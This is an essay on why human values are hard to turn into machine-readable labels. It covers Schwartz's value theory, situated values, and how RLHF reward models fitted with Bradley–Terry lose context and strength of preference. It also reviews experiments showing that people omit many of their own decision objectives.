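# Why human values are hard to turn into machine-readable labels

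## Values, annotations and the step between them

Human values are people's conceptions of what is good or important, such as privacy, honesty, independence and caring for one's family. They guide choices, so people who build technology have reason to find out what they are. Psychologists measure values with questionnaires, and designers ask about them in interviews. Over the past decade, developers of AI systems have also trained models on large collections of human judgements, partly in the hope that the models will behave as people want. The usual training methods need each judgement in a fixed form, such as a label, a score or a choice between two texts. People with time to think about a particular situation can often say a lot about what matters to them in it, but much of what they say cannot be recorded in these forms.

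### What a value is

The best-known definition comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. They are beliefs, but beliefs bound up with emotion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies, events and one another. Each person also holds them in an order of priority. Schwartz's theory names ten basic values:

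- **Self-direction**: thinking and acting independently
- **Stimulation**: excitement, novelty and challenge
- **Hedonism**: pleasure for oneself
- **Achievement**: success by the standards of one's society
- **Power**: status, and control over people and resources
- **Security**: safety and stability, for oneself and for society
- **Conformity**: holding back from acts that would upset others or break their expectations
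- **Tradition**: respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion
- **Benevolence**: the welfare of the people one deals with often
- **Universalism**: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature

Schwartz's theory arranges its ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, share a motive, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when someone's pursuit of her own success gets in the way of helping a friend. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations, but he admits that it is harder to settle whether the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added questions about values they thought were missing from the list, and no eleventh value emerged from the analysis.

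The number ten is partly a convenience. Schwartz had described the values as a continuum from the start, and in 1992 he called his own division of it "arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen values instead and tests the finer list on 6,059 people in ten countries. Researchers can merge neighbouring values to get back to the original ten. The finer division sometimes matters a lot. The shorter list uses one label, security, for both concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which the first concern strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences and the second did not predict it at all.

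A second definition comes from research on design. *Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, 2011) defines values as conceptions of what is good, and therefore of what ought to be, that guide people in specific situations. It distinguishes values from goals, which are states that someone tries to reach and can reach well enough to stop. Missing a goal is not wrong in itself, whereas violating a value can be. Schwartz does call values goals, but very abstract ones, and nobody ever finishes being honest, so some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The distinction still matters in practice, because an engineer who records a value as one more goal for the system leaves out the judgement that violating it would be wrong.

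Norms are narrower than values because they concern particular actions or situations, and values justify them. "Knock before you enter a patient's room" is a norm, and privacy is one value that could justify it.

Most of the confusion concerns preferences. A preference ranks one option above another. Someone who orders tea rather than coffee shows a preference but probably reveals nothing about what she thinks is good. Someone who prefers one employer to another may be acting on a value, or may want a shorter commute. Work on AI often treats the two ideas as one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in place of values.

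The reviewers found their sample by following citations to four well-known papers closely tied to learning from human feedback, so it probably leans towards preferences. They also had trouble applying their own labels. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but agreement was low once corrected for chance (a mean kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the general finding probably holds that researchers in this field mostly work with preferences and seldom explain how these relate to values.

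### Values in a situation

Pommeranz and colleagues use the term *situated value* for a value as it applies in a particular real-life context. In their example, a worker is asked what she finds important in her work and says she wants to be allowed to work from home. Asked why, she explains that it lets her decide whether to stay at home or travel to the office. Further questions reveal that governing herself matters to her. A researcher would write down "autonomy", and the answer would probably go under self-direction on Schwartz's list, but the worker used neither word.

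The name of an abstract value tells a designer little. Autonomy at work might mean flexible hours to one person and freedom from a supervisor to another. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes one person who defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community, and another who opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both argue from the same abstract value, so knowing that they hold it is not enough to predict which side they will take.

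*Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of variation. People interpret the same value differently. Fairness, for example, can mean doing the best for whoever is worst off, or treating like cases alike. Even when people agree on what a value means, how to honour it depends on the setting. If fairness means doing the best for the worst off, a lender should above all avoid approving loans that people cannot repay, because these push them into debt, while a hospital should above all avoid missing a diagnosis. The relative importance of values also changes with the situation and over time.

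That last point is in tension with Schwartz's view that a settled order of priorities is part of what makes something a value. Pommeranz and colleagues argue that people find general rankings hard to give because a value plays different roles in different contexts. They describe an elderly person who values privacy in general but will give up some of it for safety or health, and they conclude that one cannot call privacy her most important value overall. Both views can be right if a person's general ordering is something like an average over her life. A psychologist could learn a good deal from that average about how she differs from other people, but it could still be a poor guide to whether she wants a sensor in her bedroom.

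### What a computer receives

An *annotation* is a label, score or ranking that a person attaches to an item so that a computer can use it. Some researchers also count tasks such as writing captions for videos. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that annotation is a kind of measurement and should be checked like any other. Someone has to define a concept, turn the definition into questions and instructions, apply these to the items, and then check whether the results are reliable (the same procedure would give the same answer again) and valid (the answer captures the concept). Annotation teams mostly check whether annotators agree. Agreement helps show whether results are reliable, but it cannot establish that they are valid, because several people can misread a concept in the same way.

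The simplest form of annotation is the category label. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), three annotators read each argument and answered yes or no for each of 54 values. Such a long list of values makes annotation laborious, since the 4,780 new arguments required 774,360 answers.

A rating puts a number on a single item. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a five-point scale where 1 means an incorrect or unhelpful answer and 5 an excellent one. A ranking puts several items in order. Under the annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), people order three sentences by how much each expresses a given Schwartz value, whether or not the sentence supports it, so "I never went to church" counts as expressing tradition.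 According to the guidelines, in many cases there is no single correct answer.

A *pairwise comparison* records only which of two items a person prefers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a record in the preference data for language models usually consists of a prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the one she rejected. The format remains common because it is simple and suits the standard mathematical models of choice. Annotators sometimes give more information. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. Before training, the developers reduced each answer to which response the annotator preferred.

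These formats collect two different kinds of information, and "value data" can mean either. An annotator who ticks "tradition" beside an argument is describing the argument, not her own values. An annotator who picks the better of two responses is acting at least partly on her own values (or on her employer's instructions), but no value appears in the record.

Comparisons matter so much because of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions, has it write alternative answers to many prompts, and asks people which answers they prefer. Their choices become training data for a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the gap between two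 scores to the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring item. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that developers have to infer the underlying "reward" from the comparisons because they cannot observe it directly. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model stands in for the annotators at this stage, a limited number of human choices can shape answers that no annotator has read.

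RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI models also now supply many of the comparisons. The leading companies do not disclose their mix, but Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

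### The problem as designers met it

People had trouble recording values in a usable form before these systems existed. Pommeranz and colleagues wrote for designers, particularly those who practise value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. In one project, the designers of a system to detect falls in nursing homes had identified privacy as a value at stake, so they gave carers and relatives a virtual model of the room instead of live camera images. They overlooked the moral burden this put on the carers and relatives, who could now watch over the elderly person at all times.

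From cases like this, Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that the meanings and nuances of values, and the ways values interact, are difficult to express in a simple ranking of abstract values. They are also difficult to analyse for designers without training in techniques such as laddering, an interview that keeps asking why something is important, or photo-elicitation, an interview built around photographs. Pommeranz and colleagues said that interviews fall short too, and thought people needed a real context to talk about and help in reflecting on it.

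The 2011 complaint was that people struggle to express their values and that others struggle to interpret what they hear. In 2024, Arzberger and colleagues applied it to RLHF, where machines must also be able to read the results. They wrote that simple rankings lose the nuance, while laddering and photo-elicitation are "not as machine-readable or scaleable". This presents the problem as a trade-off between rich material that is hard to use and simpler material that lacks detail, but it also groups together difficulties that have different causes.

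People may not know what they value. Arzberger and colleagues write that people are often unaware of their situated values, and Pommeranz and colleagues suspected that people asked about values without any real-life context may answer with whatever comes to mind. If that is right, some questionnaire answers don't reflect stable values, and a more precise format would not fix this.

The worker who wanted to stay at home seems to have known quite well what she cared about, but she had no occasion to put it into words until someone kept asking. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) observe in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that values can guide action without being easy to articulate, and that interactive AI systems therefore tend to ask for preferences, which people express more readily. This is also the best argument for pairwise comparisons, which let an annotator act on a value she could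 not have named. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Even if the worker explains herself fully, turning her explanation into a label loses information. A yes/no list records only a tick beside self-direction. A comparison between two draft office policies records only which draft she chose, and the record would be the same if she had chosen it to save on train fares.

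These difficulties can look alike in the finished data. Harvey and colleagues make a similar point about annotation in general, that problems with similar results often have different sources and need different repairs. Two people who disagree about whether a text expresses autonomy may understand the word differently, or they may agree entirely but choose different labels for the same thought. A longer list of labels might help in the second case, but it would not help someone who has not yet worked out what she cares about.

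## What a ranking or comparison leaves out

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, and the formula is simple enough that one can work out by hand what it loses. Every item gets a number, its reward *r*, and the probability that a person prefers item A to item B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

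The model predicts that people will choose each item half the time if the rewards are equal, A about three times in four if its reward is 1.1 higher, and A about 95% of the time if its reward is 3 higher. To fit the model, a developer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards matter, since adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

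### One resident, two decisions

Suppose a nursing-home resident, like the elderly person Pommeranz and colleagues describe, refuses a camera in her room while her risk of falling is low. Later a new drug makes her unsteady, and she accepts one. She has no doubts about either decision.

The data contain one vote against the camera and one for it. If nobody wrote down the risk, the model has to fit both votes with a single number *d*, the reward for no camera minus the reward for a camera. The probability of both votes is σ(*d*) × σ(−*d*), which is highest at *d* = 0, so the model learns that the person is indifferent even though they were decisive both times.

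With three refusals and one acceptance, the best fit is the *d* for which σ(*d*) = 3/4, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. She never wavered, although this value looks like a moderate preference for privacy with some wavering. The ratio of three to one only reflects how often someone asked her while her risk was low. If most of the requests had come while she was taking the drug, *d* would be negative. A system that picks whichever option has the higher reward will always leave the camera out, even when she is likely to fall.

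Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing risk level *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but does not reach the reward model. Their examples include the day of the week and the annotator's identity, instructions and momentary mistakes. A reward model cannot separate their effects, so although the resident had an excellent reason to change her answer, the change has the same effect on the fitted model as a mistake.

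### Same choice, different reasons

Suppose two residents both refuse the camera. One wants to run her own life without anyone watching. The other would find a camera reassuring but refuses to avoid upsetting her daughter, who disapproves of cameras. On Schwartz's list, the first woman is acting on self-direction and the second on conformity, which lie on opposite sides of his circle. Yet their labels are identical, and would remain so after a thousand refusals each. Different values can lead people to do the same thing, which Tzeng and Dignum count among the basic obstacles to identifying values from behaviour.

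The difference between the two women shows only when their circumstances change. If the daughter stops objecting to cameras, the woman who was deferring to her will probably accept one and the other woman won't. A model given only their past choices has to predict the same choice for both. A reward model makes this kind of prediction whenever it scores a new answer.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks two options. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if we don't know the reasons behind a person's preference, she is unlikely to endorse our predictions of what she would prefer among new options. They propose to model a decision in three stages, of which a pairwise comparison records only the last. A person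 evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

### How much one answer can carry

A single comparison gives much less information than a full ranking of values. As a rough measure, ten values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying one order takes about 21.8 bits of information. One comparison gives at most 1 bit, so a full ranking needs at least 22 comparisons, even with perfectly chosen questions and perfectly reliable answers.

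Unreliable answers provide much less information. If a person picks the value she ranks higher only three times in four, each answer gives at most about 0.19 bits, and the minimum rises to more than a hundred comparisons. Ranking Schwartz's finer list of nineteen values takes about 57 bits instead of 21.8. These figures are for a single ordering, and someone whose priorities depend on her risk of falling has at least two.

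Twenty-two questions make a short questionnaire, and large preference datasets contain far more than twenty-two bits, so the count alone is a weak argument against comparisons. The argument is stronger when we consider that annotators usually compare two texts rather than two values. Someone who prefers a polite, accurate answer to a rude, wrong one has made a reliable choice, but it doesn't show whether she puts courtesy above truth. Developers also usually pool many people's answers, so even a very large dataset may hold only a few bits about any one person.

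### Pooling people who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose four users in five come from richer families and would rather see something else. The information takes only a moment to read, so they lose just 1 unit each by seeing it. The fifth user might not be able to afford college without the grant, and gains 20 units. On average, showing the information is worth 3.2 units per user. But four comparisons in five favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for showing it is lower than the reward for leaving it out by ln 4, or about 1.4, and a chatbot trained on that reward will mention the grant less.

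The paper proves that the method works this way in general. With plenty of data and every pair equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank items by their *Borda count*, a measure from an old voting rule that gives each item's average chance of beating the others. At the best fit, each item's predicted average win rate must match its observed one (up to a small correction if the developer penalises large rewards). A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must put items in the same order as their win rates, regardless of how much anyone gained from each win.

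Borda count can be a reasonable way to combine people's views. It gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes, and the paper acknowledges that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The paper also describes conditions under which the fitted order matches the order by average benefit. Roughly, the hidden context must act like the same random noise on every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because income matters enormously for information about the grant and hardly at all for most other information. The paper proves that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee recovering the order by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it is given.

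That last result assumes that each person always picks the option she likes better, however slight her preference. Real people are less consistent, which helps because their inconsistency reveals something about how strongly they feel. Someone who slightly prefers tea will sometimes choose coffee, while someone who is allergic to coffee won't. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this helps. They give each user her own utilities, numbers between 0 and 1 for how good each answer is for her, and assume that she chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry formula, in which a parameter β sets how closely her choices follow her utilities. The *distortion* of a training method is the best average utility a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's utilities, divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case, so a perfect method has a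 distortion of 1.

If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited users. The bound is about 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10.

The proof relies on a minority with strong preferences. In an example with β = 5, about one user in five gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from each other answer. The minority choose A 99% of the time, while the majority choose against it only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though it gives users an average utility of about 0.20 and the others give about 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's,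 but the logistic curve flattens out, so their choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, twice this minimum. Developers also normally keep the trained model close to the one they started from, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This is because a single set of rewards often cannot fit all the win rates of a divided population. The fit is then less accurate for pairs that came up rarely, and the constraint may leave the model with only those answers to choose between. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum exactly. Instead of using rewards, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

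These are worst cases, and they don't show how much welfare ordinary training loses. One small experiment gives an idea. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and used ratings they had held back to measure how well each method served different groups. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. So the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility, which is a real loss but nothing like a factor of five. (People may of course disagree more about privacy than about coffee.)

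### Values that do not fit on one scale

So far we have assumed that each person's utilities exist and that the only difficulty is finding them. Some philosophers deny that they exist. Versions of this claim differ greatly in strength, and they are easy to confuse because writers use the word "incommensurable" for more than one of them.

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) calls values incommensurable if they share no unit of measurement. In the weak form, no single unit measures every value. In the strong form, no unit measures even two of them, so nobody can say that fairness is worth twenty units more than pleasure. Options can still be ranked under either form, because one can be better than another even if no number expresses how much better. Incommensurability would therefore not be a problem for a reward model that only had to rank options.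 It is an objection to the calculation in RLHF, which uses the sizes of rewards because it maximises their average over possible answers.

A more serious claim is that some pairs of options can't be ranked, not even as a tie. The usual case for this is the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a legal career with slightly higher pay would have to be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem better. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good. No reward function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

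Suppose such a person chooses the better-paid legal career over the ordinary one 95% of the time, but splits evenly between music and either legal career. In a Bradley–Terry model, her even split between music and the ordinary legal career implies that the two have the same reward. The better-paid career should then also beat music 95% of the time, but she chooses it only half the time. A model fitted equally to all three pairs compromises by predicting that she will choose the better-paid career over music about 66% of the time and over the ordinary legal career about 79% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, and the first implies a preference that she doesn't have.

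Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that one career really is better and we just don't know which. Others think "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so there is no fact about whether it applies in this case. Chang thinks two options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation in which they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but neither better, worse nor equal. *Human in the Loop!* describes hard choices as choices between such options. Chang defends comparability with a chain of cases. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements would lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small step made the two men impossible to compare, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, although neither seems more creative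 and it would be odd to call them equal.

Chang holds that the relation between the options in such choices never by itself makes it permissible to flip a coin. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a report of Chang's February 2025 lecture, Cheng writes that Chang thinks people can make an option more valuable by committing to it. If so, no label collected beforehand could contain the right answer, because there isn't one yet. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily when little is at stake, as in choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

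For anyone collecting data, the metaphysics may matter less than it appears, because a forced choice makes someone who was torn look confident whichever theory is correct. Suppose Wang chooses Lisbon. He may have preferred it, found the choice hard and just picked, or found it hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The record is the same in all three cases, and it would also be the same if the supporters of ignorance or vagueness were right and he was simply unsure.

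One fix is to let annotators say that they can't rank the options. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because people would have to tell "incommensurable" apart from "equal" and "not sure", and few have had any reason to learn the difference. Relying on trained experts would make the sample unrepresentative. These problems are a good reason not to expect clean labels for incommensurability, but a much weaker reason not to offer an "I can't choose" button. Even a crude button would separate annotators who are torn from those who are confident, which is most of what a developer needs.

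Other proposals would change what the model learns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences turned out to be incomplete, and suggest giving each option a separate reward for each value, or a range instead of a single number, so that a system can recognise a choice as hard. Wang sketches an ensemble of reward models that weigh the same values slightly differently. If they all score one option higher, the system prefers it, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually won't end the disagreement, as the small-improvement argument requires. Wang's paper doesn't show that the ensemble works in practice, and someone would still have to decide which weightings are reasonable. But it does show that the one-number reward is a design choice, though a convenient one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that any replacement will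 have to be about as compact to be useful.

### What better data can recover

Much of the damage described above comes from leaving out information that developers could include. The reward model for a chatbot scores an answer together with the prompt. If the resident mentions her new drug in the prompt, the model can give the camera a high reward there and a low one elsewhere, and the Bradley–Terry formula allows this. Her case is therefore an objection to leaving out the circumstances that decide the matter, rather than to RLHF as such. Such omissions are easy to make by accident because people don't always know which circumstances those are.

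Information about the user helps in the same way. If half the users want one answer and half want another, the best single policy satisfies half of them, while a system that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone. In the coffee experiment, Brodkey and colleagues also trained a policy that received each person's group memberships as input, and distortion in the worst-served group fell from 1.28 to 1.08. When the members of a group share a favourite, the distortion for that group can approach 1. But if the information is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case bound doesn't change.

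A developer can also detect that something is missing without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a spread of scores instead of one. Annotators had made the training comparisons under two instructions, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. When the researchers trained on each set alone, the text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in one version of the model's scores. When they mixed the sets and hid the instructions, this fell to 53%. A drop like that suggests that people are answering different questions, but it doesn't show what the questions are.

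Many varied comparisons can reveal more. Suppose the resident's reward for a camera, relative to no camera, is *s* × (risk of falling) − *p*, where *s* reflects how much she cares about safety and *p* how much she cares about privacy. She will accept the camera whenever the risk exceeds *p*/*s*. By asking her about several levels of risk, a researcher can locate that threshold and learn how she trades one value against the other without her having to name either. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeated comparisons from one person would recover her utilities except for an arbitrary constant. Their pessimistic bound applies when each person makes only one comparison, or when each makes more but the method is restricted in other ways.

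This is the best reply to the complaint that comparisons are too crude. I think it answers the objection that they carry too little information, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that they leave out people's reasons for choosing as they did.

The two residents who refuse the camera would answer differently only if asked a question that varied the daughter's opinion, and a researcher would be unlikely to think of that question without talking to them first.

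What annotators are asked matters as much as the format of their answers. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two texts expresses a named value more strongly, and combined the answers into a score from −10 to 10 for each value. The models disagreed less with this method than when they rated texts directly. They disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 29% of cases, compared with 48% for direct ratings. The comparisons also matched human labels more often. Pairwise comparisons can therefore produce graded information about separate values, if someone has already chosen which values to ask about. However, the scores describe texts rather than the people who wrote them, and a person can write a persuasive defence of tradition without caring much about it.

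Annotators can also write down why they chose as they did. From reasons such as "My daughter would be upset" and "I don't want anyone watching me", a researcher can distinguish the two residents and see what to vary next. A reward model trained only on which option won doesn't use these reasons, so collecting them helps only if developers also change the training. Language models make this more practical than it once was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that they may capture roughly what many evaluative words mean, although they would be poor models of human decisions on their own. Writing reasons takes annotators longer than clicking, and the reasons help only if people can report what moved them, since a resident might write "privacy" when she was thinking of her daughter.

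## Experiments on whether people can state what they value

The resident who refuses a camera can explain why only if she knows her reason and thinks to mention it. Decision researchers and psychologists have tested whether people meet these two conditions, mostly before there was interest in training AI systems on people's answers.

### Objectives that people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. An objective is anything a person wants the decision to achieve, such as a higher salary or a home near family.

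Each student first wrote down every objective she considered relevant. She then ticked the objectives that were relevant to her on a master list of about thirty. Next she matched her own objectives to the ones she had ticked, and one of hers could match several on the list. Finally she ranked or rated the objectives by importance. The researchers counted a ticked objective as self-generated if it matched something she had written, and otherwise as recognised, meaning that she accepted it as relevant but hadn't thought of it.

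In the first study, full-time students imagined choosing a business school again. In the second, weekend students did the same but ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Students in the third study were looking for a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people.

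| | Business school | Business school, ranked a week later | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Self-generated objectives (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised objectives (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not ranked |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not ranked |

Students missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later endorsed. In the second and third studies, the excess over half could be due to chance, so "about half" is the safest summary.

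People tend to remember what matters most to them. In the first study, students missed 28% of their top five objectives, about 52% of the next five, and 56% of all their relevant objectives. The figure of 71% sounds worse than it is, because it counts every student who missed even one of their top five. The 35% who missed their top objective in the second study is more worrying. If memory were unrelated to importance, a little over half would have missed it, so the actual result was better, but not by much. The students in the first study may have favoured their own ideas because they ranked everything straight after the matching. The two studies also drew on different kinds of student, so the delay may not fully explain the difference in results.

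Bond and colleagues conclude that the objectives people miss are almost as important to them as the ones they remember. In the second study, the average rank was 5.1 for remembered objectives and 5.8 for missed ones, but this comparison covers only each student's ten most important objectives, so it probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The internship study gives better evidence, because students rated everything they had ticked on a scale from 1 to 9. Remembered objectives averaged 7.4 and missed ones 6.8. The students weren't simply rating everything highly. Mentoring other employees, an objective that the researchers had added and no student had mentioned, averaged only 2.9, and improving one's communication skills, which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7.

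Laziness doesn't explain the omissions very well either. If it did, the students in the first study who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives, but there was no such pattern. The internship students missed just as much after a week of thinking.

A skilled interviewer did not solve the problem either. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen others, to define its objectives. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, asking about customers, shareholders and their own ambitions, and then sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%. Keeney presented the full set to the group, who agreed that it described what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than ticking objectives in private, because an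 executive in a meeting may accept a colleague's objective just to agree. A company's objectives are also partly negotiated, and one executive isn't expected to remember them all.

### Remembering or agreeing

A student who ticks "allows me to meet interesting people" may have cared about this all along and forgotten it, or she may have read it and thought it sounded nice. The design cannot distinguish between these cases. If the second is common, the master list is giving students new objectives as well as reminding them of ones they already had.

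The share of objectives that people miss probably depends partly on how many the researchers listed. In all three studies students ticked about half the list (13.6 of 28 objectives, 14.3 of 31 and 14.8 of 29), and with a list half as long they would probably have had far fewer to miss. Some entries also overlap. The internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and being more attractive to employers offering full-time jobs, which many students would consider one objective. Since the item about mentoring appeared only at the rating stage, the studies also don't show whether students would have ticked an objective that the researchers had made up.

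A better test is to prompt people without naming any specific objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, did this with 295 business students, who first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. When the researchers asked some of them only to review the list and add anything missing, one student in five added anything, and the average gain was 0.55 objectives. Other students first read that people usually list less than half of their important objectives and can find more with a little thought, and they added an average of 2.8. Students who read the same message and were also asked for at least three, six or nine more objectives added an average of 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9 respectively.

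Nobody had suggested any of these extra objectives to the students, so forgetting must account for at least part of the gap. How important these objectives were is less clear. The students rated them almost as highly as their original ones (7.2 against 7.3 out of 9), but the message had told them that the objectives people miss are just as important as those they list. That claim, and the request for nine more, may have led them to rate their additions generously. A smaller study without this message found nearly the same thing. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives, then added 4.5 more when given a second page divided into categories such as "personal objectives after graduating". Those who added any rated the new objectives 7.3 on average and the original ones 7.7.

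Examples worked less well in another experiment, in which 158 business students listed their objectives for choosing a school. Students who saw four sample objectives at the start later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The samples seem to have drawn their attention away from other objectives. Memory researchers find the same effect when they show people part of a list and ask for the rest. Category headings made the initial lists longer but left the number of missed objectives at 7.9. These results suggest that a form asking about values would work better if people wrote freely before seeing a menu.

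Bond and colleagues asked students who had just listed their objectives for buying a poster why they had left some out. Of those who gave usable answers, about half said they had focused too narrowly, 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough, and only 6% said they couldn't put their objectives into words. These answers fit the idea that people know what they care about but don't bring it to mind. However, the researchers told the students in the question that people often miss objectives, and a student who had never managed to put a reason into words might not realise she had one.

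The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in the 2008 data. They sorted the objectives into four categories, ranked each person's categories by how many objectives she had thought of in each, and compared the counts with a model in which categories made no difference. In the first study, people's best category contained an average of 2.60 self-generated objectives and their worst contained 0.58, while the model predicted 1.84 and 1.36.

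But sorting the categories by their results would produce a gap even if people remembered objectives at random. Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives in categories of four, four, three and three, and remembers six of them at random. On average, her best category will contain about 2.5 of the six and her worst about 0.6. These figures nearly match the study's, so the analysis gives little support to the idea that people search too narrowly.

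In the matching stage, students often matched their own words to the master list very loosely. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts, and another matched working in a multicultural, multidisciplinary group to the chance to interact with senior managers. Bond and colleagues mention this only as a possible bias, because generous matches make people's own lists look more complete than they were. But the matches also show how much meaning can be lost when someone translates her own objective into a label that another person wrote. A researcher who saw only the labels would think that the first student cared about networking.

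### Values without reasons

Objectives for choosing a school differ from abstract values. A student can forget to write "geographic location" without doubting that she cares about her family, because she has not connected that value to the decision. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) describe this step from a general value to a particular case as a "bridging task". Judges do it explicitly when they explain how equality or freedom bears on a case, while in ordinary life people may do it without noticing. The experiments on objectives are mostly about this step, so they are good evidence about people's values in particular situations but poor evidence about whether people know that they value honesty.

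In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested whether abstract values are truisms, meaning beliefs that almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. If they are, people may hold them firmly yet have few reasons ready to support them. Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for holding particular values. They argued that this shouldn't change the values much if people already had good reasons, but in the first experiment the values did change.

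The second experiment tested whether any amount of thinking unsettles people's answers. The researchers gave some participants reasons supporting their values, and only the participants without these reasons changed their values when they analysed them. That fits the claim that people lack reasons for their values, but someone who has just read several good arguments for helping others may also keep her answer because the arguments persuaded her. In that case, the experiment shows that researchers can stabilise a value by supplying reasons, which is worrying for anyone trying to measure it.

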